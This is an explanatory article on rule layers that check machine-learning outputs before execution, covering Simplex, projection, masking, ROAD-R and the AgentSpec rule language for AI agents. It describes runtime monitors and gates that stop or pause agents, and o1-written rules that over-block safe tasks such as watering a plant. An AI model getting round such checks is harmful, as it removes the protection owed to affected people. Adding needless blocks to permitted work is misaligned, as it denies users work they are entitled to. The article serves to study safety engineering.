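# Rule-based checks on the outputs of machine-learning systems in driving, medicine and finance

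## What an output rule layer is

An output rule layer is software that checks each decision of a machine-learning model against rules written by human experts before the decision takes effect. The layer allows decisions that satisfy the rules and changes or blocks those that don't. Developers use these layers with models that control cars, suggest prescriptions or trade shares. Nobody can prove that a large model will behave acceptably in every situation, but a rule against prescribing two particular drugs together is short enough to read, test and enforce.

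In an illustrative example, a driving model outputs a command to accelerate at 6 metres per second squared while the car is travelling at 25 metres per second on a motorway. The car's engineers have set the limit at 3, the most the car can physically deliver at that speed, so the rule layer reduces the command to 3 and passes it to the throttle.

A clinical model recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection. The patient already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and a rule forbids the combination because it can cause severe muscle damage. The layer can't fix this by reducing a number, so it holds the order and refers it to a pharmacist.

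A fund worth €1 million has a 10% cap on any single stock and already holds €80,000 of one company's shares. A trading model orders another €60,000 of them. The order alone is only 6% of the fund, but it would bring the holding to 14%. The output rule layer reduces the order to €20,000, the most the cap allows.

*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open-source software, found rules in project code that limit acceleration, ban incompatible drugs and cap investment in a single stock.

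### Definitions and notation

The proposed output, y, is what the model puts forward before any rule applies: the acceleration of 6, the clarithromycin order, the €60,000 purchase. The state, s, is whatever else the rules need, such as the car's speed, the patient's drug list or the fund's present holdings. A rule is a test on y and s together that comes out true or false. The allowed set, C(s), contains every output that passes all the rules in state s:

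C(s) = { y : every rule holds for y in state s }

The executed output, z, is what the system does in the end. There are three possibilities:

- z = y, if y is in C(s);
- z = y′, some other member of C(s), if the layer changes the output;
- z = f(s), a fallback, if the layer rejects the output and takes a prepared action instead, such as stopping the car or calling in the pharmacist.

The allowed set depends on the state. The €60,000 order is acceptable for a fund that holds none of the shares but unacceptable for one that already holds €80,000 of them, so a layer must check the fund's holdings as well as the order. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety mechanisms for aircraft and other vehicles, describes the same kind of device as a mapping from a state and the main controller's desired input to an actual input. The device's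 first aim is to keep the system safe. Within that limit, it keeps the actual input as close as possible to the desired one.

Rules for moving vehicles must also cover what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet hit anything, but no command can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that break no rule now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, the safe set is the states where v² ≤ 2bd. With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 25 metres of road, the limit is 20 metres per second. A useful rule rejects any command that would take the car outside the safe set.

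A fallback need not belong to C(s); for example, a referral to a pharmacist is not a prescription. The requirement is stricter for vehicles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), a design for obstacle detection in self-driving cars, assumes that the fallback itself satisfies the rules and leaves the car in a state where another safe action is available. It also assumes that the checker never passes an output that breaks a rule, and that the safety software runs only in the conditions for which it is valid. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the executed output is always in the allowed set.

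The proof considers each of the three outputs their layer can return. The first is the model's original proposal, and the second is a new proposal that the model computes after receiving the rules it broke. The layer returns either proposal only if it passes the check. The third is the fallback, which the proof assumes is safe. The theorem shows only that the output is in C(s), so the layer can still return an output that does harm without breaking any rule (a missed harm).

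### The Simplex architecture

The design comes from control engineering and was not originally meant for machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems while they were running. Operators were keeping outdated controllers because a faulty update could halt a whole plant. The standard protection was to run several copies of a program and take the majority output. This did not help with updates, because the old copies outvoted the new ones until most had been replaced, and then a bug in the new version made the system fail.

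Simplex let new software control a physical system as long as the system stayed within its safety limits. If it didn't, a simple, trusted controller took over. In one demonstration, audience members rewrote the program that balanced an inverted pendulum, adding whatever bugs they liked, and their changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

Lui Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

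Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result fails the check or comes too late, the slow program sorts the list instead. In the notation above, s is the original list, y is the fast program's answer, C(s) contains the correctly sorted versions of the list, and f(s) is the slow program's answer.

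Sorting is unusually easy to check, because the check determines whether the answer is right. Sha points out that this is often impossible for a command to a physical system. Engineers can sometimes determine, however, whether the system would stay within its stability limits if it carried out the command. Simplex rejects any command that might take the system outside those limits and accepts the rest without establishing that they are right. Most rules in medicine and finance are also of this weaker kind. For example, a medication order that passes every interaction rule may still be for the wrong drug.

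The argument for this arrangement is that it leaves engineers less to verify. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a checker is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, because the verifier can ignore speed, comfort, profit and every other goal that complicates the main controller. Engineers don't have to do more verification when the main controller grows or repeat it when the controller changes, which saves a lot of work if developers retrain the model often.

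Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for computing safe sets in advance scale poorly to systems with many variables and may give a set much smaller than necessary, so the layer would also stop harmless outputs. They also say a checker should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

Some of the clearest examples check the actions of people or conventional software. Sha's examples include a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump has to be safe regardless. The Boeing 777 pairs a sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one derived from the 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range that the simpler one can handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds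 before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up.

Simplex remains the standard reference for systems with learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases runtime protection on it, arguing that testing and verification before deployment cannot reveal everything such a system will do.

### How often developers write such rules

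In an early count, Arshid and colleagues took 16 keywords, including healthcare, finance and drones, from the European Union's description of high-risk AI and searched for them in the topic labels on GitHub, the largest public host of source code. They found 12,523 projects written mainly in Python. Of these, 173 depend on the Hugging Face transformers library, a popular toolkit for running pretrained models. For each of the 173, they traced the model's output through the code to the point where the program used it.

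In 45 of the 173 projects (26%), the output was used to make a decision. Of these, 16 were in healthcare, 9 in autonomous driving and 5 in finance. The survey classifies 36 of the 45 as fully automated and 9 as having a person in the loop. One of the automated projects, DriveVLM, sends sensor data to a vision-language model and applies the throttle and brake commands it returns, with no approval step.

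Forty of the 45 projects process the model's output in some way before using it, and 5 use it raw. The figure of 40 is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes code that merely tidies text. The survey sorts the processing into five types, and a project can appear under more than one:

| Type of processing | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | 13 | Pattern matching that extracts the answer when the model ignores the requested format |
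| Expert rules | 11 | A cap on the investment in a single stock |
| Feedback loop | 9 | A trading strategy tested on past data, adjusted and tested again |
| Several models compared | 9 | A diagnosis chosen by agreement between models |
| Confidence threshold | 7 | An email filter that acts only above an 80% probability of phishing |

Only the 11 instances of expert rules count as output rule layers here. They come from at most 11 projects, so at least 34 of the 45 projects used a model to drive decisions without an output rule layer.

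These numbers come from a small, narrow sample that could not have included a driving system written in C++ or a bank's private trading code. One author classified the projects by hand and a second checked the results. Twenty of the 45 projects only make recommendations, which Arshid and colleagues concede may not always count as automated decisions. Most importantly, the survey did not measure whether the rules work, including how many harmful outputs they stop or how many acceptable ones they block.

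### How rules differ from other safeguards

A format check tests only the shape of an output, so it would accept an order for 5,000 milligrams as well as one for 500. A confidence threshold relies on the model's own number, and a model can be confidently wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that in driving, uncertainty estimates can flag outputs that may be unreliable but give no deterministic guarantee. An expert rule that forbids a drug pair applies whether the model gives its output a probability of 51% or 99%.

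A second model can catch mistakes that no rule covers because it can assess the whole case, but it can also be wrong, sometimes in the same way as the first. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a scheme for vetting changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, separates fixed rules from model judgement. A gate enforces the admission procedure on every change, but the judgement about whether a change is sensible is still probabilistic and depends on how well the developers have calibrated it.

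Constraints learned in training are the easiest to confuse with a rule layer, because the same rule can be used both in training and in the layer. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, trained a neural network in simulation to turn left across oncoming traffic. A rule-based emergency brake could override the network, which incurred a penalty each time this happened during training. The penalty made unsafe proposals less likely but could not rule them out, and Aksjonov and Kyrki point to earlier learning methods designed for safety whose vehicles still collided after training. They therefore kept the brake active after training, in case the network encountered a situation unlike any in its training.

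Human review also differs from a rule layer because a reviewer can use knowledge that nobody has written down. In one medical project in the survey, the system pauses whenever a critical prediction needs professional approval, and a clinician confirms or rejects it. Review is usually fast enough for a prescription but too slow for an emergency stop. The two safeguards also work well together, since the fallback when a rule rejects an output is often to send it to a person.

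### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Arshid and colleagues classify all 45 projects as high-risk under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and state that the Act requires a human in the loop for such systems. They add that users could in principle fill this role by watching the system at work, but that the software does not explicitly build it in. This last point can apply only to the 36 fully automated projects. They also find that 25 of the 45 projects may breach the terms of use of the models they run. Fourteen, for instance, use OpenAI's GPT models, whose terms restrict automating high-stakes decisions without human review.

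The legal reading is too broad. The EU AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so a keyword search cannot settle whether a system is high-risk. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and a program that picks shares does not obviously resemble either. The oversight duty is also looser than a requirement that a person approve every decision. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

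These duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives creditworthiness assessment as an example for Annex III and medical devices for Annex I. The EU's vehicle-approval regulations cover cars separately. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the high-risk duties only if their developers significantly change the design afterwards.

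## How experts turn knowledge into rules

A pharmacist knows that two drugs are dangerous together, and a brake engineer knows how quickly a car can stop. Before a rule layer can use either fact, someone has to write it as a test on the proposed output y and the state s. Most such tests take one of six forms, shown here with illustrative numbers:

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a ≤ y ≤ b | Acceleration must lie between −8 and 3 metres per second squared |
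| Limit on the rate of change | −rΔt ≤ y − z₀ ≤ rΔt, where z₀ is the previous executed output and Δt the time since then | A steering angle may change by at most 20 degrees per second |
| Forbidden pair | not (A and B) | No patient may take clarithromycin and simvastatin together |
| Total budget | y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ ≤ B | Technology shares may make up at most 30% of a fund |
| Condition on the situation | if P(s), then y ≤ b | In fog or rain, speed may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour |
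| Sequence over time | if A happens now, B happened earlier | A booking program may cancel a reservation only after looking it up |

A budget limits a total, so it can catch problems that a range for each individual value misses. For example, four technology holdings of 9% each are within a 10% cap on single stocks, but their total of 36% exceeds the 30% budget.

Sequence rules need the most information, because the layer has to keep a history of what the system has done. The reservation rule comes from *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. In words, its formula is:

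for every call c₁ that cancels reservation x, there is a call c₂ that looks up reservation x′, where c₂ comes before c₁ and x = x′

Without the condition x = x′, the agent could look up one booking and then cancel another. Most rules for agents are simpler. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that typical rules cap the size of a payment, limit the agent to a list of approved tools or require confirmation before a deletion. Checking these rules requires only the pending call and perhaps a flag set earlier in the session. The study also found that the value of sequence rules depends as much on what the log records as on the rule language. If the log doesn't record which booking the agent looked up, no rule language can express a useful test of x = x′.

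### Where the limits come from

Some of the numbers in these rules come from physics. Friction limits a car's braking to about μg, where μ measures the grip between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, that is 7.8 metres per second squared.

Other limits come from hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could do harm and work backwards from each one to a limit that prevents it. The stopping rule v² ≤ 2bd, for example, starts from the hazard of hitting a wall. For engineering standards, a committee agrees on a limit, often with a safety margin, and everyone in the industry uses it, so companies don't have to repeat this work.

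The ban on taking clarithromycin with simvastatin is based on clinical evidence from patients who took both. Experts can weigh such evidence differently, which is one reason drug databases disagree about which pairs to flag.

Some rules come from law, such as speed limits, and others from convention, such as a fund's own 10% cap, which its managers could have set at 8% or 12%. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) adds ethics, local driving culture and the limits of the car's equipment as sources. For instance, a car may have to drive slowly because its computer can only process the scene so fast.

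Limits set by physics and limits set by convention have different justifications, and only the conventional ones allow exceptions. If a model outputs a command to brake at 12 metres per second squared on ordinary tyres, the command is a mistake, and blocking it loses nothing because the car could not have carried it out. A fund's holding of 10.5% is hardly riskier than one of 9.5%. The fund's rule-based check blocks it because the managers have promised to stay under 10%, and they could reasonably make an exception. The law makes exceptions too, such as allowing an ambulance to cross a red light in an emergency.

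A physical limit is only as accurate as the measurements in it. On ice, the friction coefficient μ may be 0.1, which limits braking to about 1 metre per second squared. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), experts write a physical model with explicit bounds, and software turns it into a rule layer and a list of statements to prove. The resulting safety proof holds only while the assumptions and bounds hold. Physical limits also exclude very little, since a car can physically accelerate gently towards a pedestrian.

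### Breaking a rule and doing harm

Experts write rules to prevent harm, but an output can break a rule without doing harm, or do harm without breaking one:

| | Would do harm | Would do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks a rule** | Correct block | False block |
| **Breaks no rule** | Missed harm | Correct pass |

If a patient stopped taking simvastatin last month but the drug list still includes it, blocking clarithromycin because the two drugs interact is a false block. An order for the wrong drug that passes every interaction rule is a missed harm.

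Tightening a threshold trades missed harms for false blocks. Imagine that an agent proposes 1,000 bank transfers, of which 20 are harmful, and that a rule stops every transfer above a set amount:

| Limit | Harmful transfers stopped | Missed harms | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| €1,000 | 13 | 7 | 90 |
| €200 | 18 | 2 | 400 |

Lowering the limit from €1,000 to €200 blocks 5 more harmful transfers but also 310 more harmless ones, or 62 for each additional harmful one. The change is worthwhile only if a harmful transfer costs more than 62 times as much as blocking a harmless one.

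Every limit involves this trade-off, but a rule that uses more information can improve it. If the layer exempts transfers to recipients the customer has paid before, it will avoid most false blocks but miss any harmful transfers to those recipients.

### ROAD-R: rules for road scenes

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to write a large set of rules for a learned system in *ROAD-R*. They used 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car in Oxford. Earlier researchers had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and chosen labels for it from a list of 41, which covered what it was, what it was doing and where it was. The rules apply to a detector's description of the scene, before any driving decision is made.

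Each rule is a clause, a list of statements of which at least one must be true. Two examples are:

- not red, or not green (a traffic light cannot show both);
- not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist (anything that is crossing is one of these).

Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together. Two require every box to have a label for what it contains and, unless it contains a traffic light, a label for its location. The other 27 mostly link an action to the road users that can perform it. Together, the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

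The team drafted the rules by hand, removed any that followed from the others and kept only those that every human-labelled box satisfied. They left out norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people break them. Although nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, they also dropped that rule, because human labellers had wrongly marked some boxes as doing both.

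Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) restored that rule in *ROAD-Waymo*, a larger dataset of American roads. They used 251 rules to check the work of human annotators and returned each violation for correction. After four rounds, no violations remained and the annotators had corrected the labels of 6,276 tracked objects.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors on the Oxford videos without giving them the rules. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and most broke about two. All six sometimes reported a light as both red and green.

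The 90% figure probably overstates how often the detectors' labels broke the rules. For the master's thesis *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, Packo (2024) retrained one of the detectors and counted violations only in boxes with at least one label. Violations were least common at confidence thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4. At lower thresholds the detector assigned more labels, including more forbidden pairs, and at higher thresholds it assigned fewer and more often left out a required one. Packo suspects that the original count included empty boxes, which automatically break a rule, but did not have the code to confirm this.

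Giunchiglia and colleagues then corrected the predictions so that they all satisfied the rules. Their simplest method, a form of projection, changed as few labels as possible but lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. A second method prioritized changing the labels on which the detector was least reliable, and never lowered accuracy.

The best detector's accuracy rose from 30.78 to 31.81 on a 100-point scale when the team combined correction with a training penalty for breaking rules. With the penalty alone, accuracy reached 31.78, so the penalty accounts for nearly all the gain. But the penalty did not significantly reduce the number of violations, and only the correction guaranteed that none remained.

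With a different split of the videos, Packo found that the original corrections slightly lowered accuracy, from 33.03 to 32.87 at best. A new method based on the model's confidence in each label raised it to 33.10. The original methods failed on one image in which the detector had found two cyclists but given neither a location. They added "parking", the location label with the worst record, because they penalised changes to it least. The corrected output satisfied every rule, but one cyclist was at a junction and the other was in a cycle lane.

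Later results on training with rules are mixed. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) reports gains of up to 3.95 points when training used only 20% of the labelled data. With all the labelled data, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.23 points to a gain of 1.03, depending on the method used to turn the logic into a penalty. Khan and colleagues saw modest gains, but training took about 2.75 times as long.

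A model can also follow driving rules for the wrong reason. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes models that confuse pedestrians with red lights and still make the right decision in every training example, because the car must stop for both. If such a model drove an ambulance that was allowed to cross red lights, it could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and kill them.

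### Rulebooks: what to do when rules conflict

Experts usually write rules one at a time, and in some situations no action satisfies them all. If a cyclist falls in front of a car that is too close to stop, the car may have to hit the cyclist or cross a solid line. The allowed set C(s) is then empty, and a layer with only hard rules must use its fallback.

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks to handle such conflicts in the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule gives a possible path a violation score, where zero means full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook also ranks the rules. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better.

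Here are illustrative scores for the cyclist, with the collision rule ranked above the line rule:

| Path | Collision score (impact speed, metres per second) | Line score (metres driven over the line) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 5 | 0 |
| Brake and swerve | 0 | 12 |

Swerving around the cyclist scores worse on the line rule but better on the higher-ranked collision rule, so the car swerves. It would do the same if it had to drive 1,200 metres over the line. A system that added weighted scores for the two rules could rate hitting the cyclist as the better option if the distance over the line were long enough.

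The ranking can be contentious. Censi and colleagues tested a case in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The team capped braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, which led to a faster impact.

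Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Developers can leave less important priorities open. For instance, a car passing a parked vehicle might cross the lane boundary to leave more space or stay in its lane and pass closer, depending on which rule the developer ranks higher.

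In 2019 the company's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The planner uses these rules to choose among paths, so a rulebook is not an output rule layer. However, such a layer could use the same ranking when C(s) is empty.

### AgentSpec: a rule language for AI agents

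Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing rules that apply to agents in many fields. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. This one makes an agent ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Just before the agent makes a transfer, the software runs the check and pauses the agent if the recipient is not a family member. The check therefore describes the situation that needs action, unlike the formulas above, which describe what the layer allows.

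A rule can stop the agent (a hard rule), ask the user (a soft rule), run a prepared action, or have the language model plan again after being told which rule it broke. In driving, a rule can also adjust the planner's settings. For example, when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, one rule sets minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

The language has no operator for "before" or "after", so the developer of a sequence rule has to program the history into the check.

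With hand-written rules, a driving system obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken traffic laws or got stuck. Such rules also stopped a household robot from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories tested. Without them, it had completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The robot's completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, which gives a rough idea of how often the rules wrongly blocked a safe task.

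Agents that write and run code produced 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 belonged to two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless and let them run, including all 24 flagged for unsafe handling of stored data.

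*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, found no significant effect from similar gates on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading language model, write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The robot result is harder to interpret because the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as precision, which normally means the share of stopped cases that were risky. It also reports a recall of 70.96%, which would normally mean that the rules missed 29% of the risky cases.

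Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One protected only the system files named in its examples, and another applied the fog and rain speed limit only in the fast lane. Others were too rigid, such as a rule that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant, and one that made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

A rule-based layer enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that checking outputs against an incorrect rule gives false assurance. It advises teams to keep their rules under version control, test them and have colleagues review them.

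## What happens to an output that breaks a rule

When a proposed output y breaks a rule, the layer can respond in seven main ways:

| Response | What the layer needs | What the system executes |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Only the rules | Nothing, or nothing until a person decides |
| Clip | A range for each number | The nearest end of the range |
| Project | A measure of distance between outputs | The closest output in C(s) |
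| Remove forbidden options | A list of options, checked before the model chooses | The model's choice among the rest |
| Pick the nearest candidate | Several alternatives to y | The allowed one closest to y |
| Ask again | A model that accepts the broken rules as input | The new proposal, if it passes |
| Fall back | A prepared action f(s) | That action, whatever y was |

Designers often combine ways of handling an output that breaks a rule. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a 5G mobile network that first projects each action onto limits from telecoms standards. If a separate risk estimator still detects a danger, the controller repeats an action that it verified earlier.

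### Blocking and clipping

Blocking suits decisions that can wait, such as a prescription, but a car or an aircraft needs a command at every moment. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) consider it unacceptable for software such as ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, to abort in flight when it detects a broken rule. The software therefore has to correct the output instead.

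Clipping is the simplest correction. For a range from a to b, the executed output is

z = max(a, min(y, b))

This handles each number separately, so it can't properly enforce a rule about a combination of numbers. Suppose a model assigns extra work to two server racks, A and B, in a room that is at 25°C and must not get hotter than 27°C. Each unit of work on rack A heats the room by 1 degree, and each unit on rack B, which has poor ventilation, heats it by 2. The model proposes 2 units on each rack, which would bring the room to 31°C.

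How much work rack A can take depends on how much rack B is doing. Engineers could limit each rack to two-thirds of a unit, which would keep the room at or below 27°C. But this limit would also forbid running 2 units on A and none on B, which is harmless.

### Projection

Projection considers all the rules together and looks for the smallest change that satisfies them:

z = the y′ in C(s) that minimises ½‖y′ − y‖²

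Here ‖y′ − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two outputs, and the ½ only simplifies the algebra. If y is already in C(s), the distance is zero and z = y.

Finding z usually requires an optimisation program, but there is a short formula for a single linear rule. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used it to protect systems during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The rule has the form c + g·y ≤ C, where c is the present value of some quantity, g contains the effect of each part of the output on it, and C is the limit. The projection is

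λ = max(0, (c + g·y − C) / (g·g))

z = y − λg

In the server room, c = 25, C = 27, g = (1, 2) and y = (2, 2):

- g·y = 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, so the predicted temperature is 31°C, which is 4 degrees too high;
- g·g = 1² + 2² = 5, so λ = 4/5 = 0.8;
- z = (2, 2) − 0.8 × (1, 2) = (1.2, 0.4).

The room now reaches 25 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 27°C, exactly the limit. The formula cuts the work on rack B more because B produces more heat per unit.

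With several rules, Dalal and colleagues calculate λ for each and apply only the largest correction. This works if no more than one rule limits the corrected output. Suppose the only rules are that neither rack may take more than 1 unit, and the model outputs (3, 2). The values of λ are 2 and 1, so the method corrects rack A and returns (1, 2), which still breaks the rule for rack B. The true projection is (1, 1). Dalal and colleagues argue that their assumption is reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is the closest. Corners caused no trouble in their simulations.

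In their system, people set the limits, but a small neural network learns g from 1,000 runs of random actions. They tested it on four simulated tasks, in which a model moved a ball inside a box or steered a spaceship between walls. With the layer, the model broke no limits in ten training runs per task. Penalising the model for approaching the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six distances they tried.

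The layer also had a safety margin. In the ball tasks, it started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9, although the walls were at 0 and 1. More accurate predictions did not always make the layer safer. When the team collected data by repeating one random action throughout each run, the network predicted better but the layer protected less well.

Projection has a unique answer if the allowed set is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed outputs is also allowed. The set of safe ways to pass a parked lorry is not convex, because the average of passing on the left and passing on the right is a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) notes that designers commonly replace the true safe set with a convex region inside it. This makes the calculation easier, but projection then changes some outputs that were safe.

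Projection also needs a meaningful measure of distance between outputs. A dose of 600 milligrams is closer to 500 than to 200, but no drug is obviously the closest to clarithromycin.

### Why the closest output may not be the best or the safest

Projection picks the allowed output closest to the proposal, which may not be the most useful one. In the server room, it assigns 1.2 units of work to rack A and 0.4 to rack B, or 1.6 in total. Running 2 units on A and none on B gets more work done at the same temperature, but is slightly further from the proposal.

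The closest output also depends on the units. If engineers measured the work on rack B in half-units, each change to it would count for twice as much, and projection would return no work on A and 1 unit on B. The rules and the proposal would be the same, but the system would do only 1 unit of work in total. A designer who combines steering angles with accelerations must also choose how to weigh them.

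Projection normally puts a corrected output on the edge of the allowed set, which leaves no room for error. If rack B heats the room slightly more than the engineers believed, the room will exceed 27°C. In simulations of moving systems, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) also found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the allowed set was often small at the step after a projection to the edge, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly make it very small. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the edge.

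A small correction can also stop an action from achieving its purpose. If a model outputs a sharp swerve around an obstacle and a steering limit halves the turn, the car may hit the obstacle at an angle. Braking in a straight line could be much safer, even though it is further from the model's output.

### Choosing among a list of options

When a model chooses from a list, the layer can remove forbidden options before the model chooses. This technique is called masking. The layer sets the probability of each forbidden option to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total. For example, a clinical model gives clarithromycin 60%, amoxicillin 30% and doxycycline 10%. If the patient takes simvastatin, the layer removes clarithromycin, and the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

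If the patient is also allergic to penicillin, the layer removes amoxicillin and doxycycline's probability rises to 100%. The new figure no longer shows that the model gave doxycycline a low probability. A careful design would refer the case to a pharmacist when the removed options had most of the original probability. Masking also requires the layer to check every option, which is easy for three antibiotics but harder for a continuous range of steering angles. Krasowski and colleagues could mask continuous outputs only by approximating the allowed set as a box with the same centre as the full range.

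Leino and colleagues developed a related method that reorders a classifier's scores. ACAS Xu gives one of five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small neural networks, but the networks broke some of the safety rules written for them. One rule forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

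Suppose "clear of conflict" scores highest in this situation and "weak left" comes second. The smallest reordering that satisfies the rule swaps them, so the drone turns left. The rule does not determine which turn is correct, so that choice still depends on what the network learned.

Leino and colleagues prove that their method keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it. The method can therefore reduce accuracy only where the rules forbid the correct answer. If the rules contradict each other, it returns no answer. In tests on three datasets, the method added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds, and this delay does not depend on the size of the network.

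A layer can also check several complete candidates and execute the allowed one nearest to the proposal, as the self-driving planner SafetyNet does with paths. Krasowski and colleagues describe two similar designs. In one, the model ranks several actions and the layer takes the highest-ranked safe one. In the other, the layer tries random actions near the rejected proposal and uses a fallback if none is safe. Both can miss a good action that is not among the candidates.

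### Building the rule into the network

Some newer methods make the last step of the network produce only allowed outputs. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, combine two networks. A task network makes the best prediction it can, and a safe network produces an output that satisfies every rule. The final output is a blend:

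z = (1 − α) × task output + α × safe output

The method uses the smallest α that satisfies the rules. If the task output breaks one rule, α is the amount by which it breaks the rule, divided by the sum of that amount and the margin by which the safe output satisfies the rule. If the task output breaks several rules, the method calculates α for each and uses the largest.

In the server room, the task output (2, 2) is 4 degrees over the limit. If the safe network proposes no extra work, its output is 2 degrees under the limit, so α = 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 and the blend puts two-thirds of a unit of work on each rack. The room reaches exactly 27°C, but the system does 1.33 units of work, compared with 1.6 after projection. But the blend needs no optimisation program while the system is running.

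In the version that Constante Flores and colleagues work out in detail, the safe network is a decision rule, a fixed linear formula that turns the input into an output. The hard part is choosing the formula's coefficients, which an optimiser does before deployment. It chooses them so that the output satisfies the constraints for every input in a specified range, with as much margin as possible. This requires the set of allowed outputs to be convex and never empty, and the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the specified range.

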